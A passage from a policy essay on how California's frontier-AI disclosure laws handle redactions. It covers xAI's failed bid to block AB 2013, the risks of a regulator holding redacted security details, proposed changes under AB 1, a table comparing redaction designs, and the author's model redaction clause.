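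Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he ruled that xAI was unlikely to succeed on its takings claim "as pled". He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own datasets too "generalized" and "abstract". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes a more favorable finding, that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a company normally has to show that it is likely to succeed.

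The ruling did not end the case. According to PPC Land, the judge held that xAI had the right to sue, partly because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. xAI appealed, and in July 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

xAI had run into the problem that developers face when they write a redaction note. It had to describe its secrets specifically enough to convince a reader without giving them away, and its description was too vague. Courts can deal with this by letting a party file the details under seal, which is another form of the two-version design.

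Hattingh expects SB 53 to be safer from this kind of challenge than AB 2013 because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks and already exempts trade secrets. The public-interest exception would remove part of the advantage that comes from exempting trade secrets.

A duty to explain redactions could also face a free-speech challenge because it compels a company to speak. xAI has also brought a First Amendment claim against AB 2013, as IAPP notes. Hattingh thinks states can meet such claims by requiring only factual commercial statements reasonably related to safety. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Requiring a developer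 to note which number is missing seems easier to defend than requiring it to comment on how dangerous its own products are.

### The developers' case, and the danger of a central file

Developers have good arguments for strong protection. A court can compensate a developer whose secret is published, but it can't make competitors forget it. According to Hattingh, xAI also argued that most people would find the details of its training data unintelligible and uninteresting. They probably would, but outside researchers can read those details on the public's behalf.

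The most practical argument for strong protection is that it can lead developers to write fuller documents. If a company fears that an official will release its secrets, its lawyers may keep them out of the framework altogether. This is a good reason to keep disputed text hidden until an appeal ends, but not to let developers decide every dispute themselves.

Developers may also doubt that the government can protect their files. In January 2024 an intruder got into a system where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept security plans and vulnerability assessments for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken files, but warned companies that their information might have been exposed. A regulator that collected every frontier developer's redacted passages, each with an explanation of how to exploit it, would hold a file very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

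The law can make this file smaller. The regulator could read security passages at the developer's offices, as Illinois auditors may have to, and keep only its conclusions. The developer could also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the full document, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. If the developer later changed a word, the fingerprint would no longer match. The developer should add a long random string to the document before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, a thief with the fingerprint and the published version could guess the redacted words, trying "every 7 days", "every 30 days" and so on until the fingerprints matched.

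Journalists and competitors may also request the regulator's files under public records laws. SB 1047 would have exempted both the safety protocol and the audit report from California's public records law. A new law should also exempt the confidential justifications for redactions, since they may reveal more than the redacted passages.

### What California may change

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026, to strengthen SB 53 (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would also lower the computing threshold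 for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 mentions no change to the redaction clause. But the bill would recast all of SB 53, so anyone who wants to keep or amend the clause will need to compare the two texts line by line as the bill moves through the Legislature.

The evaluators could affect redactions more than new wording would. The state would choose them, so developers couldn't choose lenient ones. Legislators should expressly require evaluators to check redactions and give them a way to report the results publicly. Legislators should also settle how the clause fits with another part of AB 1, which would let the Office of Emergency Services order the disclosure of information about a safety incident. Such an order might cover a passage that the developer had lawfully redacted.

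Other recent proposals would not change the redaction rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes a November state report that recommends baseline standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and powers to shut down dangerous models and cap self-improving AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training.

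The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify*, comes closest to addressing the problem. It takes its title from a phrase in the state-commissioned *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under a "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The Carnegie report's summary makes no recommendation on redactions, but its logic supports one, because SB 53 relies on trust for redacted passages and provides no routine way to verify them.

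Congress could override these state rules. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No member of Congress had formally introduced it by early December.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What still leaks | Main cost | Likeliest abuse |
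|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to the regulator only | That something is missing, and where | The public can't test the reasons | Developers send weak reasons because nobody reads them |
| Public and confidential versions | Whatever the public version describes | Two explanations for each redaction, and staff to compare them | A needlessly vague public version |
| Same wording for everyone | The choice to redact | Readers can't tell a strong claim from a weak one | More redactions, because each is so easy |
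| Fixed categories | Very little about any one developer | Harmless facts and good news stay hidden | Broad categories, or failures disguised as routine details |
| Auditors | Whatever the auditor's comments add | Fees, and more people who know the secrets | Lenient auditors and narrow assignments |
| Expiry dates | Renewals, and old facts that are still true | Repeated reviews | Automatic renewal |

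The two-version design is the best foundation because only it lets an official compare what the public was told with what the developer knows. Fixed categories can reduce how much the reasons for redactions reveal about security details, where leaks are most dangerous, and random checks can limit officials' workload. Expiry suits trade secrets better than security details because commercial value usually fades, while a security schedule may stay in use.

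### A model clause

This clause is the author's illustration and does not come from any law or bill. "The Office" stands for whichever agency the legislature chooses, and the numbers are starting points for debate.

> 1. A developer may redact only the words it must withhold to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Text that a developer cuts from its working framework before publication counts as redacted.
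> 2. A developer may not redact a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it.
> 3. The Office shall publish a short list of security details that every developer must replace with the same standard line. The list may not include test results or failures to follow a stated practice.
> 4. For any other redaction, the developer shall state at the gap which question the missing text answers and which interest the redaction protects. It may use a broader description only if the Office agrees in confidence that the required description would cause harm.
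> 5. Within 14 days of publication, the developer shall give the Office a confidential justification for each redaction, including those under paragraph 3, and a secure digital fingerprint of the full document. Public records laws do not apply to either.
> 6. Each year the Office shall inspect at least a quarter of each developer's redactions, chosen at random. It shall read security details at the developer's premises and shall not copy them.
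> 7. Anyone may ask the Office to inspect a redaction. The Office shall acknowledge every request in the same words and shall not announce the result separately.
> 8. If the Office objects to a redaction, the developer has 30 days to respond or propose other wording. The text stays hidden until any appeal ends.
> 9. Each year the Office shall publish, for each developer, how many redactions it inspected and how many the developer then shortened or withdrew.
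> 10. A trade secret redaction ends after three years unless the Office renews it. The developer shall keep the full text of each redacted document for two years after the document's last redaction ends.
> 11. Paragraphs 2 and 10 apply only to documents that a developer first publishes at least one year after this section takes effect.

Under this clause, every framework would carry the same line about the intervals between log reviews, so a thief would learn nothing from seeing it in this one. The developer would have to tell the Office that it had no alarm. The clause wouldn't let the Office order it to install one, but someone outside the company would at least know it was missing.
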